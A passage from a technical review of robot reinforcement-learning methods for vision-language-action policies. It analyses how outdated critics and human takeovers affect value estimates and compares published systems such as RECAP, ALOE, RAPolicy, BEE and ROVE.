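Yu and colleagues compared their frequent small rounds with rare large ones, using the same amount of data and the same number of training updates. The box task, for example, had 16 rounds instead of 2. Frequent rounds raised the average success rate across the three tasks by 32.8 percentage points. More frequent critic updates may have contributed, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the policy was also updated more often and so performed better when collecting later rollouts.

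### Old critics in finished policies

The most direct experiment on old critics took the policies from the last three checkpoints and replaced only the critic that supplied their cached values. The replacement was either a critic trained only on demonstrations or the critic from the end of the warm-up. The table gives the average success and standard deviation across the three checkpoints.

| System | Box assembly | Laundry folding | Magnetic bus |
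|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with its own critic | 96.7 ± 2.9% | 88.9 ± 10.2% | 76.7 ± 5.8% |
| Same policies, critic from demonstrations | 80.0 ± 13.2% | 71.1 ± 20.4% | 40.0 ± 10.0% |
| Same policies, critic from after the warm-up | 85.0 ± 13.2% | 68.9 ± 10.2% | 50.0 ± 10.0% |
| Trained without value caching | 81.7 ± 2.9% | 48.9 ± 30.1% | 43.3 ± 5.8% |
| Trained without the warm-up | 81.7 ± 7.6% | 60.6 ± 18.3% | 50.0 ± 10.0% |
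| RECAP | 71.7 ± 16.1% | 64.4 ± 7.7% | 43.3 ± 5.8% |

Both older critics lowered success on all three tasks, by an average of 24 percentage points for the critic from demonstrations and 19 for the one from after the warm-up. The percentages correspond to 60, 45 and 30 trials on the three tasks. If those trials were independent, each of the six drops would be between two and three standard errors. Yu and colleagues reused the main experiment's results as the reference instead of testing old and new critics side by side, so a change in conditions between sessions could account for some of the difference, though it would have to act in the same direction on every task.

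The researchers conclude that value caching needs estimates adapted to the current policy. The experiment does show that these policies depend on the values they receive. In two laundry examples, the researchers kept the images fixed and changed only the cached values. In the first, the robot had lost its grip on the garment. With its own critic's values, the policy opened the gripper wider than it did with the older values and prepared another grasp. In the second, the robot had just grasped the seams again. The policy kept the gripper closed with its own critic's values, but with the older ones it predicted opening the gripper near the end of the action chunk, which could have dropped the garment.

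### Were the old critics wrong, or just unfamiliar?

A policy that learned to use one critic can act wrongly when given another, even if the new critic is accurate. Suppose the new critic predicts 0.1 less than the old one in every state. Its advantages in the middle of an episode are almost the same. But if the policy has learned to release a flap when the cached value reaches 0.6, it will release it too late.

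The critic from demonstrations is an extreme case, because it predicts a different quantity. Its targets are the fraction of a demonstration that has elapsed, so halfway through a one-minute box assembly it should predict 0.5. The later critics learn a discounted chance of success, with a discount of 0.999 per step at 100 steps per second. Thirty seconds before a certain success, the correct prediction is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the demonstration critic replaced a later one, a policy that had learned to associate 0.05 with a half-assembled box would receive 0.5 instead. Some of the harm from this swap may therefore be unrelated to how well the critic describes the current policy.

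The critic from after the warm-up is a fairer test because it had already trained on discounted success, but its targets still differ slightly from those in the autonomous rounds. Whenever an operator took over during the warm-up, the researchers added a second copy of the rollout that ended at that moment with no reward. This taught the critic to give low values to situations where the robot gets stuck. The researchers kept adding these copies while operators were correcting the robot, but in the autonomous rounds the critic trained only on complete recordings. Its predictions for situations where the robot is stuck should therefore have risen over time, even if the robot had not become any better at escaping from them.

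The older of the two critics did more harm than the newer one on the box and the bus, by three trials each, but less on laundry, by one trial. This is too little evidence to show that the harm grows with a critic's age. The policies had used the old critics' predictions at earlier stages of training, but thousands of later updates with newer values may have overwritten what the policies learned from them.

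The policies trained without value caching succeeded in 58% of trials on average across the three tasks, compared with 64% and 68% for the policies with outdated values. On this evidence, using outdated values was no worse than using none.

Two experiments could help show whether success fell because the old critic was inaccurate or because the policies were unfamiliar with it. One is to run the old and new critics on the recorded evaluation rollouts and compare both with the actual outcomes, which takes no robot time. The other is to train a second up-to-date critic from a different random seed and swap it in. If success fell as far as it did with the old critic, the policies would be sensitive to any change of critic. Yu and colleagues report neither test and give no error figures for any of their critics.

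The result also doesn't transfer directly to RECAP, whose policy runs without the critic, so a stale critic can do harm only through the training labels. One could test for this harm by labelling the same rollouts with an old critic and a new one, training a policy on each set of labels, and comparing the policies.

### Ninety-six robots without a critic

*Learning from Fleet Experience* avoids the problem by learning without a predicted return. Its policy first learns from demonstrations and human corrections. Then up to 96 robots work on their own, and people only reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or failure.

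The system uses failed attempts to choose what the policy practises. For each failure, it takes up to three seconds of the recording, stopping about a third of a second before the end. It then searches a store of successful attempts for stretches with similar camera features and joint positions in the same order. It typically keeps the ten closest matches, adds a second on either side of each, and trains the policy on these stretches more often. It never uses the actions in the failed attempt as examples to imitate.

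Much of this signal updates as experience grows. Each new failure prompts a new search, and the store keeps only a moving window of successes, so old attempts eventually drop out. However, the researchers freeze the image encoder at the start of this stage, because if it changed with the policy, new failures could not be compared with the stored successes. The search therefore has to rely on old features to represent new situations.

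The retrieved movement also might not have prevented the failure, even if it is a close match. The robot grasped the portafilter at the wrong angle, for example, and failed to insert it several seconds later. In a case like this, a search over the last three seconds would find good insertions, but the policy needed a better grasp.

On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. Across five tasks, the final policies reached 93.3% to 99.2%, in 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. These figures measure the policy's success but don't show how often the search picked the right stretch. The search also has fewer failures to use as the robot improves. For phone packaging, 1,000 attempts produce about 208 failures at the initial success rate and about 17 at the final rate. A large fleet can make up for this by making more attempts.

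### Measuring the error by round

Plotting critic error for each round would take little or no extra robot time. The π\*0.6 team also used its evaluation rollouts for T-shirts and shorts as training data, so there are recordings with known outcomes from each policy. One could test every critic on every policy's rollouts and put the errors in a grid with a row per critic and a column per policy.

The most useful cells compare a critic before and after its refit. The error before the refit shows how far the critic has fallen behind the newest policy. Refitting the critic on most of that policy's rollouts and testing it on the rest would show how much of the error the refit removed. The refits would be keeping the critic up to date if the remaining error stayed level as the policy improved, but not if it grew from round to round. The grid should list errors separately for successes and failures,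 because their proportions change as the policy improves.

A system like that of Yu and colleagues already does half of this test, because the critic labels each new batch before training on it. Researchers would only have to record its predictions and compare them with what happened next. The eight autonomous checkpoints for box assembly, at 20 rollouts each, would give 160 unseen rollouts, but at a success rate of 96.25% only six would be failures. The successes would be enough to test whether the critic's predictions rise at the right pace during a successful assembly, but six failures are far too few to test whether it recognises an assembly that is about to fail.

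## Do human corrections distort the critic?

After taking over, an operator fixes what went wrong, then either finishes the task or hands control back to the robot. During training on the recording, the policy imitates the operator's actions, and the critic learns from an outcome that the robot might not have reached alone.

### Why every correction counts as positive

RECAP gives corrective actions a positive label whatever the critic predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that "human experts always provide good corrective actions". Later in the paper, they write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections mostly fix large mistakes and help with exploration. Both can be true if a mediocre correction is still better than what the robot was about to do. But the label is binary, so a hesitant correction gets the same label as a perfect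 one.

*ROVE* (2026), a training method from XPENG Robotics, disputes the assumption for humanoids. Its operators wear a VR headset and must match their own pose to the robot's before they take over. Even skilled operators spend the first moments hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position. A policy that imitated all the interventions did worse on both test tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated too. By contrast, the same kind of imitation beat RECAP in SimPT, where a scripted expert supplied the corrections.

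A policy trained on corrections also learns the operator's pace. In *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one person corrected a simulated robot's failures with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller whose settings limited each movement command to a quarter of the full range. The original demonstrations contained commands about three times as large. After further training on the corrections alone, a policy's success rate from normal starting positions fell from 43.9% to 14.0%, which the researchers attribute partly to slow movement. RECAP mixes corrections with other data, so the effect should be weaker there. Still, a critic that counts time could mark down slow corrections if the always-positive rule didn't prevent it.

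RECAP's rule matters most when takeovers are common. In *ROVE*, people controlled the robot for 25.5% of the deployment time in the whiteboard-erasing task and 4.5% in the toaster task. If RECAP's rule were applied to this data and 40% of the remaining frames were positive, corrections would make up 46% of the positive examples in the whiteboard task and 11% in the toaster task. As takeovers become rarer, the critic therefore selects a larger share of the examples the policy imitates, so its errors matter more.

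### What the critic learns from a rescue

Suppose that from some state in a folding task, the policy alone succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that ruins the attempt. An operator watches 100 attempts and rescues all 60 that go wrong. The success probability a Monte Carlo critic learns depends on how the researchers score those 60.

| Score for the rescued attempts | Prediction before the mistake | Prediction after the mistake | Change |
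|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40% | 0% | −40 points |
| Success | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Left out of the data | 100% | no data | unknown |
| One copy as a success, one as a failure | 62.5% | 50% | −12.5 points |

Only the first row describes the robot acting alone. If a rescue counts as a success, the mistake appears not to reduce the chance of success. Leaving out the rescued attempts gives the same result, because the remaining 40 all succeeded. Real operators are less reliable than the one in this example. The operator in *FailPoint-X* succeeded in 88.8% of attempts, and at that rate the second row's prediction before the mistake would be about 93%.

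A prediction of 100% is correct for the robot and operator together, so it would be the right forecast for a factory where someone always stands by. But the advantage labels need to show which of the robot's own actions are worth repeating.

RECAP's reward also counts time, so a mistake followed by a slow rescue is still penalized, but no more than ordinary slowness would be. Suppose a clean attempt takes 300 steps and a rescued one takes 500. If 40% of attempts are clean and 60% are rescued, the critic predicts 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 500 = 420 steps. After a 50-step window that contains the mistake, 450 steps remain, so the window's advantage is 420 − 450 − 50 = −80. If the robot had been left to fail, with failure counted as 10,000 steps as in the earlier T-shirt calculation, the advantage would have been about −3,900.

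A fast operator can reverse the sign of the advantage. If rescued attempts take only 250 steps in total, the critic predicts 270 steps at the start. The mistake then has an advantage of 270 − 200 − 50 = +20, and the clean movement has 270 − 250 − 50 = −30. The policy would learn from these labels to make the mistake, because the operator then takes over and finishes the task faster than the policy would.

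The same prediction can also mean different things as supervision declines. Suppose the policy alone succeeds 40% of the time in the first round, but an operator watches half of the attempts and ensures that those succeed. The recorded success rate is 70%. In a later round, the policy succeeds 70% of the time without intervention. A critic fitted to either round predicts 70%, although the robot has improved by 30 points. If the policy hadn't improved, the recorded rate would have fallen to 40%, as though the robot had got worse. Giving the critic an input that indicates whether an operator was on duty would separate supervised success rates from the policy's own.

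### How published systems score a takeover

Neither the main text nor the appendix of the November paper by Amin and colleagues specifies whether an episode counts as a success if the operator rescued it, for example by finishing folding a shirt. Whole episodes with corrections, including the autonomous parts, are "optionally" added to the dataset. The labeling could affect many episodes, since 287 of 737 diverse laundry episodes and about half of the espresso episodes included corrections.

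The last row of the table corresponds to the scheme of Yu and colleagues, which adds a second, unrewarded copy of each rescued attempt. This restores some of the blame, but in the example the prediction before the mistake is still 22.5 points too high for the robot acting alone.

*ROVE* divides an intervention episode into the autonomous rollout, the operator's adaptation and the recovery, and adds a penalty at the end of the adaptation. Each step has a reward of −1, and the penalty is 500, the same as for a failed autonomous attempt. The robot's approach to the mistake and the operator's adaptation therefore both lead to a penalty, while the recovery can still have a good return. In the example with the fast operator, adding this penalty to every rescue changes the mistake's advantage from +20 to −180 and the clean movement's from −30 to +270.

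*ROVE* also tests where to put the penalty. With an advantage window of 50 steps, the whiteboard policy succeeded in 65% of trials when the penalty came after adaptation and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. The paper's explanation is that an early penalty leaves the hesitant movements inside the part that counts as recovery. With 20 trials per policy, though, the difference is three trials. The default setup reached 80%, but it also used a shorter window, so the reported 30-point gap between it and the early-penalty policy doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's placement.

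*ValueFormer* (2026) uses the operator's control signal to label intervals of failure automatically. The critic's target dips smoothly around a takeover. Frames from shortly before the takeover until the operator lets go get half weight in the critic's training, partly because the actions during a takeover are the human's. Only 20% of the training frames come from these automatic labels, which are noisier than hand-made ones.

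It is hard to tell from a takeover when the robot went wrong, because people rarely react to one bad action. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions and found that the robot's current action, relative to the best available, was about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. But recent progress had stalled or reversed before they took over. Operators in *ROVE*'s toaster task likewise waited until the robot had missed the slot three to five times. A system that labels a fixed stretch before each takeover as bad will therefore mislabel some harmless movements and miss some earlier mistakes.

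A critic can still favor the wrong actions when failures are explicitly penalized. Li and colleagues trained a critic with a reward of −1 at the end of each failed stretch and +1 at the end of each recovery, then used its advantages to decide how often the policy should train on each action chunk. When they checked the weights, recoveries averaged 1.54, while the robot's actions around the failure averaged 5.63. Li and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possibility is that recoveries start from the states that the failing actions lead to, so their success raises the critic's predictions for those states. Recoveries were so numerous that they still supplied 94.7% of the training samples, and the policy recovered about as often (53.5%) as one that simply imitated them (51.9%).

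Scoring every takeover as a failure creates another error if some takeovers were unnecessary. Suppose the robot succeeds unaided in 40 of 100 attempts and operators rescue the other 60. If 15 of those 60 would have recovered without help, the robot's true success rate is 55%, but the critic learns 40%. This error can grow as the policy improves if operators keep intervening in situations the robot has since learned to recover from. Researchers could measure the error by having operators signal when they would take over, then letting the robot continue in a random tenth of the cases where that is safe. The outcomes would show how often the robot succeeds from the states in which people normally rescue it.

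### BEE and the consistency of corrections

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different group than PAVE, one that works with the robotics company AgiBot. It keeps the VLA frozen and trains a small residual policy to adjust each action chunk the VLA proposes. A critic scores the adjusted chunks, and the residual policy learns to raise that score while the robot works, without advantage labels.

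When an operator overrides a chunk, BEE stores both the VLA's proposal and the operator's action. A separate correction model learns to predict the difference between them. For each dimension $i$ of the action, such as one joint at one time step, it estimates the action the operator would take, $\hat{a}_i$, and how much such corrections vary, $\sigma_i$. The residual policy then maximises the critic's score, with a cost for moving away from the VLA's proposal, under the constraint

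$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed limit. In a phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections varied about threefold across the arm's seven joints. The same deviation therefore counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the most variable one. The policy stays close to the operator where corrections agree and has more freedom where they don't. A learned multiplier also sets how strongly the constraint applies in each state.

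The researchers compared BEE with the original VLA and two other methods that leave the VLA frozen. RLT also learns from corrections, but replaces the stored proposal with the operator's action. DSRL uses no corrections and searches over the random noise from which the VLA generates its movements. Every trained method could use up to 90 robot episodes per real task and 45 for the simulated task. The researchers tested each policy in 60 trials per task.

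| Method | Phone charging | Snack hanging | Cloth aligning | Bowl placing (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLA | 90.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% |
| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| BEE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Human control while training RLT | 22.5% | 62.1% | 85.3% | 26.2% |
| Human control while training BEE | 12.2% | 17.0% | 65.3% | 27.4% |

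The phone and cloth figures cover only the final, precise part of the task. RLT has no public code, so the researchers rebuilt it. Their version reached 96.7% success on phone charging with about three times as much online data. DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections directly, lowered success on phone charging from 90.0% to 63.3%.

Their ablations changed how the corrections influence the policy. On snack hanging, the variant that hid the VLA's proposal from the correction model had the lowest success rate, followed by the variant that imitated the raw corrections without a correction model. A third variant, which applied the constraint equally to every dimension, matched the full system on phone charging, where there was little room to improve, but fell far short of it on snack hanging.

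None of these variants changes how the critic scores a takeover. Three of the four tasks give a reward of 1 on completion and 0 before that, and the fourth, cloth aligning, uses a camera-based measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues describe no penalty or cut-off at a takeover, so a rescued attempt appears to earn the same reward as an unaided one. The critic's bootstrapped target limits the distortion because, like one of the two targets in ALOE, it continues from the current policy's next action instead of the operator's. The rescue therefore doesn't directly raise the value of the robot's last chunk before the takeover. But because the operator has just overridden the policy at that point, the data may contain few outcomes of the policy's own action there, and the critic has to extrapolate from what the operator did.

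Human actions are also overrepresented in the critic's training. Half of every batch comes from a buffer that holds only corrected chunks, and the other half comes from all online experience. For phone charging, people controlled the robot for 12.2% of the online steps, but roughly 56% of the critic's examples contain human actions. The paper shows that the correction model's estimated spread follows the real spread of the corrections, but it reports no comparison of the critic's predictions with actual returns.

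BEE takes this two-buffer arrangement from HIL-SERL, a 2025 method for training robots with human takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) also describes HIL-SERL as storing corrections in both a demonstration buffer and an online one. This double storage explains why corrections carry extra weight, but not how HIL-SERL scores the robot's actions before a takeover. In BEE's comparison, HIL-SERL never succeeded on snack hanging or bowl placing, and the operator was in control over 90% of the time. HIL-SERL had to learn its policy from scratch in a few dozen episodes, so the result is weak evidence about its treatment of corrections.

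### Recoveries the robot would not find

Snack hanging also shows why researchers use corrections despite these problems. The original VLA failed all 60 trials, and a critic trained only on such failures could not learn which actions lead to success. BEE, which uses corrections, reached a success rate of 85%, while DSRL, which does not, reached 13.3%, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

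Li and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They restarted policies partway through failures that none of the policies had trained on, at the three easiest of five difficulty levels. Imitating corrections raised the recovery rate to 51.9%, compared with 22.5% for the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. The gap was wider in 154 states from which the original policy had failed all three attempts, with recovery rates of 46.8% after training on corrections and 3.7% after training on demonstrations.

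A few corrections can be enough if the system also learns from when they occur. *OopsieRecover* (2026) gives a vision-language model the robot's actions before the takeover, the operator's correction and a written comment, and prompts it for possible explanations of what went wrong. With five to eight corrections per task, its policies completed an average of 61.0% of the task on real robots, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

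## Should the critic judge the current policy or the recorded behaviour?

A critic trained on episodes in which an operator rescued the robot can learn to predict what the two achieved together, or it can try to estimate what the current policy would have achieved alone. ALOE (2026) evaluates the current policy. RAPolicy and Learning while Deploying, also from 2026, build the critic's targets only from recorded actions, because a critic's score for any other action is partly a guess.

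### Three training targets

For a recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the rival targets are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_{\text{observed}} &= r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T \\
y_{\text{recorded}} &= r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \\
y_{\text{current}} &= r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(s_{t+1}, a')\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The observed return is the Monte Carlo target, and the other two bootstrap. The recorded-action target is also known as SARSA.

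Suppose a phone lies slightly crooked over its box. In half of the recordings, an operator nudged it straight, which led to success 90% of the time. In the other half, an older policy pressed down, which succeeded 20% of the time. Targets based on the observed returns or the recorded actions both give this state a value of 55%. The current policy nudges four times out of five and presses down otherwise, so its true chance of success is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76%. The current-policy target gives the correct value by reweighting the two known scores. But if the current policy has started to twist the phone instead, which no recording shows, the critic's score for the twist is an extrapolation, and the target uses that score directly.

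*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* derives that the observed return and the recorded-action target have the same average. This holds when a single policy made the recordings, but the averages can differ when the recordings come from a mixture of policies. Suppose an old policy and an operator carry a shirt to the table in the same way, but from there the old policy succeeds 50% of the time and the operator 90%. Only the old policy ever started from a tangled pile. Observed returns value the pile at 50%. Bootstrapping values it at 70% if both made equally many recordings, because the score for carrying the shirt averages both endings. Joining fragments of different recordings is usually a strength of bootstrapping, but here it overestimates the old policy's success rate by including the operator's results.

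### How ALOE evaluates the current policy

Yang and colleagues object that the observed and recorded-action targets describe a data policy that no robot can run. ALOE therefore uses the current-policy target, with two changes meant to keep it stable.

The first change is to score whole action chunks. For a chunk $\mathbf{a}$ of $h$ steps, the target is

$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^h\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}' \sim \pi}\left[Q(s_{t+h}, \mathbf{a}')\right]$$

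The critic adds up the rewards that the recorded chunk received, then assumes that the current policy takes over. Information about success or failure now moves back 50 steps at a time instead of one, so it crosses a 10,000-step laundry episode in 200 jumps instead of 10,000. Because the critic receives the entire chunk as input, it scores the whole movement that earned those rewards. If it scored only the first action, looking several steps ahead would normally mix the effects of the recorded policy's later actions into that score.

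In ALOE's ablation, success was 70% with one-step and 5-step targets, 80% with 15-step targets and 85% with 50-step targets. Throughput rose from 52.9 to 83.3 tasks per hour. Each success rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 15-point gap between the shortest and longest targets is about two standard errors of the difference.

The critic still doesn't exactly match the running policy. It assumes that the policy commits to all 50 planned steps, but on three of the four tasks the robot executes only 5 before it plans again, and on phone packing it executes 25.

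The discount also limits how much the choice of target can matter. At a discount of 0.99 per step and 50 steps per second, a penalty ten seconds away counts for less than 1% of its size. A phone assembly takes about 80 seconds. The scores from ALOE's critic therefore depend mainly on the next few seconds, and who acts after that affects them very little.

### The lowest of several critics

ALOE's second change guards against overestimates. Several critics share one network but have separate outputs, and the policy update uses the lowest of their scores:

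$$Q_{\text{pess}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \min_i Q_i(s, \mathbf{a})$$

Taking the minimum changes little when the critics agree about a chunk. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum of two critics is on average 0.56$\sigma$ below their mean, and the minimum of four is 1.03$\sigma$ below. This should therefore lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions the most, provided the critics don't all make the same mistake about them. Yang and colleagues describe taking the minimum only when they update the policy, so an overestimate can still enter the critics' training targets.

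In tests of the rule under unfamiliar conditions, the success rate was 60% with one critic, 70% with the minimum of two, 75% with the minimum of four, and 45% with the average of two. There is no obvious reason why averaging two critics would be so much worse than using one, and with standard errors of about 6 percentage points, chance may have contributed to the whole pattern.

Pessimism also works against ALOE's purpose. Suppose the current policy has just learned a recovery with a true return of −100, and the recordings contain an older recovery with a true return of −120. The four critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 30 for the new recovery and 5 for the old one, so their minimums are about −131 and −125. ALOE would then rate the old recovery 6 steps better than the new one, when it is actually 20 steps worse. Yang and colleagues said that a critic of recorded behaviour would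 underrate this kind of newly learned recovery.

### From scores to policy weights

ALOE computes a recorded chunk's advantage by subtracting the average pessimistic score of chunks that the current policy would choose in the same state. The advantage then sets a training weight:

$$w = \exp\left(\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{A}{\beta}, -\epsilon, \epsilon\right)\right)$$

A chunk with an advantage of $\beta$ gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of $-\beta$ gets 0.37, so the policy imitates the better chunk about seven times as strongly. The clipping keeps any one example from dominating. Without it, success was 2 to 5 points lower on three tasks, and the policy's training loss varied eight times as much.

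ALOE trains the policy to imitate only recorded chunks, so if the critic overrates a movement that the current policy produces but the recordings don't contain, the policy isn't trained to repeat it. The overestimate does harm indirectly, by raising the baseline and so lowering the weight of every recorded chunk in that state.

### ALOE on four real tasks

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered phone packing, laundry folding and product sorting. The revised version adds phone assembly and a comparison with RECAP. All methods started from the same imitation policies, and each final policy made 60 attempts per task.

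| Method | Phone packing | Laundry folding | Product sorting | Phone assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| DAgger | 43.3% | 43.0% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 65.0% | 52.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| RECAP | not tested | not tested | not tested | 70.0% |
| ALOE | 80.0% | 58.7% | 87.0% | 95.0% |

DAgger here means imitation of the successful data. Advantage-weighted regression is the most useful comparison, because it updates the policy as ALOE does but uses a Monte Carlo critic. ALOE beat it on every task, by 11 points on average. With 60 independent trials for each success rate, that average is nearly three standard errors from zero, although only the phone assembly gap is convincing on its own. The gap was wider on unfamiliar objects in the sorting task, where ALOE scored 68.8% and advantage-weighted regression scored 38.8%.

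This supports ALOE's critic as a whole but doesn't isolate the benefit of evaluating the current policy, because the Monte Carlo critic also takes no action as input, has a single output instead of several, and predicts a distribution over 256 bins instead of one number. Comparing ALOE's critic with an otherwise identical one that uses the recorded-action target would isolate that benefit.

RECAP and weighted regression share a critic in this experiment but differ by 10 points on phone assembly, so up to 10 points of RECAP's 25-point deficit there may come from how it uses its labels. Yang and colleagues labeled the top 10% of autonomous samples positive. Labeling the top 40%, as RECAP usually does, might have suited the task better because the initial policy succeeded in only 10% of attempts.

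The results by round on phone packing suggest that the better critic put ALOE about one round ahead of weighted regression. ALOE's success rate after each of five rounds was 10%, 15%, 45%, 65% and 80%, while weighted regression's was 5%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 65%. Each round ended after 50 successful episodes, so a weak policy may have needed more attempts or more help to complete one. On phone assembly, both methods with Monte Carlo critics fell by 5 points in the second round while ALOE gained 10, though a 5-point drop could easily be noise.

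### Low scores for deliberate shaking

Yang and colleagues tested whether ALOE's critic gives high scores to actions it has never seen. They made the robot shake at random where it should have inserted a part precisely, and the critic scored the shaking below the movements that led to insertion. The critic also scored actions from successful episodes above those from failed ones in similar states.

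A critic that failed the shaking test would be dangerous, but passing is only modest evidence that a critic is reliable, because random shaking looks nothing like useful work. The test doesn't cover the actions that enter ALOE's targets, which are the current policy's own plausible attempts, perhaps a grasp two centimetres from any recorded one.

In another diagnostic from phone assembly, ALOE's critic gives high advantages to approaching and grasping a part, while the Monte Carlo critic gives them to closing the gripper on nothing. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often either critic is wrong. ALOE's critic also correlated better with realised returns, a comparison that covers more data. But with a reward of −1 per step, returns rise steadily as a successful episode nears its end, so a critic can score well partly by tracking elapsed time.

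### RAPolicy's case for recorded actions

In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the ALOE team, argue against using sampled actions in the critic's targets. The critic's errors about poorly covered actions could enter those targets, and the policy could then learn from the errors and propose more such actions. The paper describes this as a possible feedback loop, not an inevitable failure.

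RAPolicy uses the value of the next state in its target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, and learns $V$ only from the scores of recorded chunks. $V$ is an expectile of those scores rather than their average, because training penalises it more for falling below a score (weight 0.7) than for lying above it (weight 0.3). For the crooked phone, with recorded actions worth 90% and 20%, the average is 55% but the expectile is 69%, because 0.7 × (90 − 69) = 0.3 × (69 − 20).

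RAPolicy predicts the returns a policy would get if it favoured the better recorded actions, so it doesn't quite predict the returns of the recorded behaviour either. The method comes from implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm for learning from fixed datasets, and it can anticipate some improvement without scoring any new action.

The recordings also stay up to date, because the robot keeps running during training and receives a new policy after every 20 critic updates and 5 policy updates. Half of each training batch comes from a buffer of human interventions and the 20 fastest successful episodes so far, so the buffer improves as the policy does. The policy update uses advantage weights like ALOE's.

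One robot arm learned four separate tasks, starting each from 10 demonstrations, with a training budget of one to two hours. Each final policy made 20 attempts per task.

| Method | Plug charger | Pick banana | Stack blocks | Wipe whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| ALOE | 30% | 55% | 5% | 50% |
| EXPO-FT | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
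| RAPolicy | 100% | 95% | 70% | 80% |

EXPO-FT is another method for training a VLA with human interventions. In a further experiment, one policy learned five tasks together. Its success rate rose from 52% to 88% over 50 trials, compared with 70% for HG-DAgger. That comparison didn't include ALOE.

### Is the comparison fair to ALOE?

The average gap of 51 points is too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 trials per task. But the version of ALOE in this experiment ran under conditions quite different from those of the original.

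ALOE normally collects a round of data, trains the critic for 10,000 updates and then trains the policy for 5,000. Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran it continuously instead, so that no method left the robot waiting. They started from 10 demonstrations instead of 50 to 150. The reward was 10 for success and 0 otherwise, without ALOE's penalty for each step. The VLA's action chunks had 5 or 10 steps instead of 50, and short chunks did worse in ALOE's ablation. ALOE also improves slowly at first. On phone packing it reached only 15% after two rounds and 100 successful episodes, so a budget of an hour or two might end before its strongest period.

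The comparison is therefore a fair test of which system learns faster in two hours on one robot, but a poor test of which training target is better, because the two systems also update their policies differently. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues kept RAPolicy's critic but gave it ALOE's policy loss, success on the charger task was still around 10% after 40 minutes. ALOE's weak result on that task could therefore come from the policy loss alone.

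A more controlled experiment kept RAPolicy's policy update and changed only the critic's target, so that it scored an action predicted by the current policy at the next state. On the charger task, the only one tested, this version had reached 10% rollout success after 40 minutes and about 40% after 120. The original, anchored version reached 100% within 30 minutes.

Computing time explains part of this difference. Each change to the policy makes the predicted actions out of date, and replacing them made every group of updates take more than three times as long. The altered version therefore completed fewer updates in 120 minutes than the anchored one would in 40. With a threefold slowdown, it would still have completed more updates than the anchored version needed, so speed probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

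The remaining difference can arise even if the critic makes no errors. Suppose an operator's movement lines up the plug with the socket. From there, operators finish the task 90% of the time, while the current policy, which has barely learned it, finishes 10% of the time. Before the movement, the rates were 50% and 5%. A critic of recorded behaviour credits the movement with 40 percentage points. A perfectly accurate critic of the current policy credits it with 5, because the robot would probably still fail from the better position. With RAPolicy's reward and weighting formula, and no discounting, the movement's training weight would be 20 under the first critic and 2.7 under the second.

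So evaluating a poor policy accurately can give a weak training signal. RAPolicy's expectile increases the contrast because it is designed to favour the better recorded actions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the slow learning to unreliable value targets, but they don't measure the critic's error in either version. Their direct evidence about the anchored critic is two plotted episodes. In one, the predicted value rises from 4.3 to 9.6 as the robot lifts a block and carries it to another. In the other, it falls when a person moves a lemon out of reach, then recovers.

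### Learning while Deploying: a distribution over recorded actions

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also anchors the critic to recorded actions. Its system, LWD, trains one policy for eight tasks on a fleet of robots, so the data is far more varied than RAPolicy's.

LWD has two parts to its critic. A $Q$-function predicts a single number for a state and an action chunk. A value model then looks at a state and predicts how the $Q$-scores of recorded actions there are distributed, over 201 bins. To build a target for the preceding chunk, LWD takes a quantile of this distribution:

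$$y = r + \gamma^H\, \mathrm{Quantile}_\tau\big(V(s_{t+H})\big)$$

where $r$ is the chunk's reward and $H$ is its length, 30 steps or one second. With $\tau = 0.75$, the target assumes that the robot continues with an action better than three quarters of those recorded in similar states. LWD lowers $\tau$ where the distribution is spread out:

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{base}} - \alpha\, \mathcal{H}$$

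with limits at both ends. Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the distribution's entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is in one bin and 1 means it is spread evenly. The base is 0.6 for training on the existing data and 0.9 once the robots are running, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. An entropy of 0.5 would thus give 0.45 in the first stage and 0.75 in the second.

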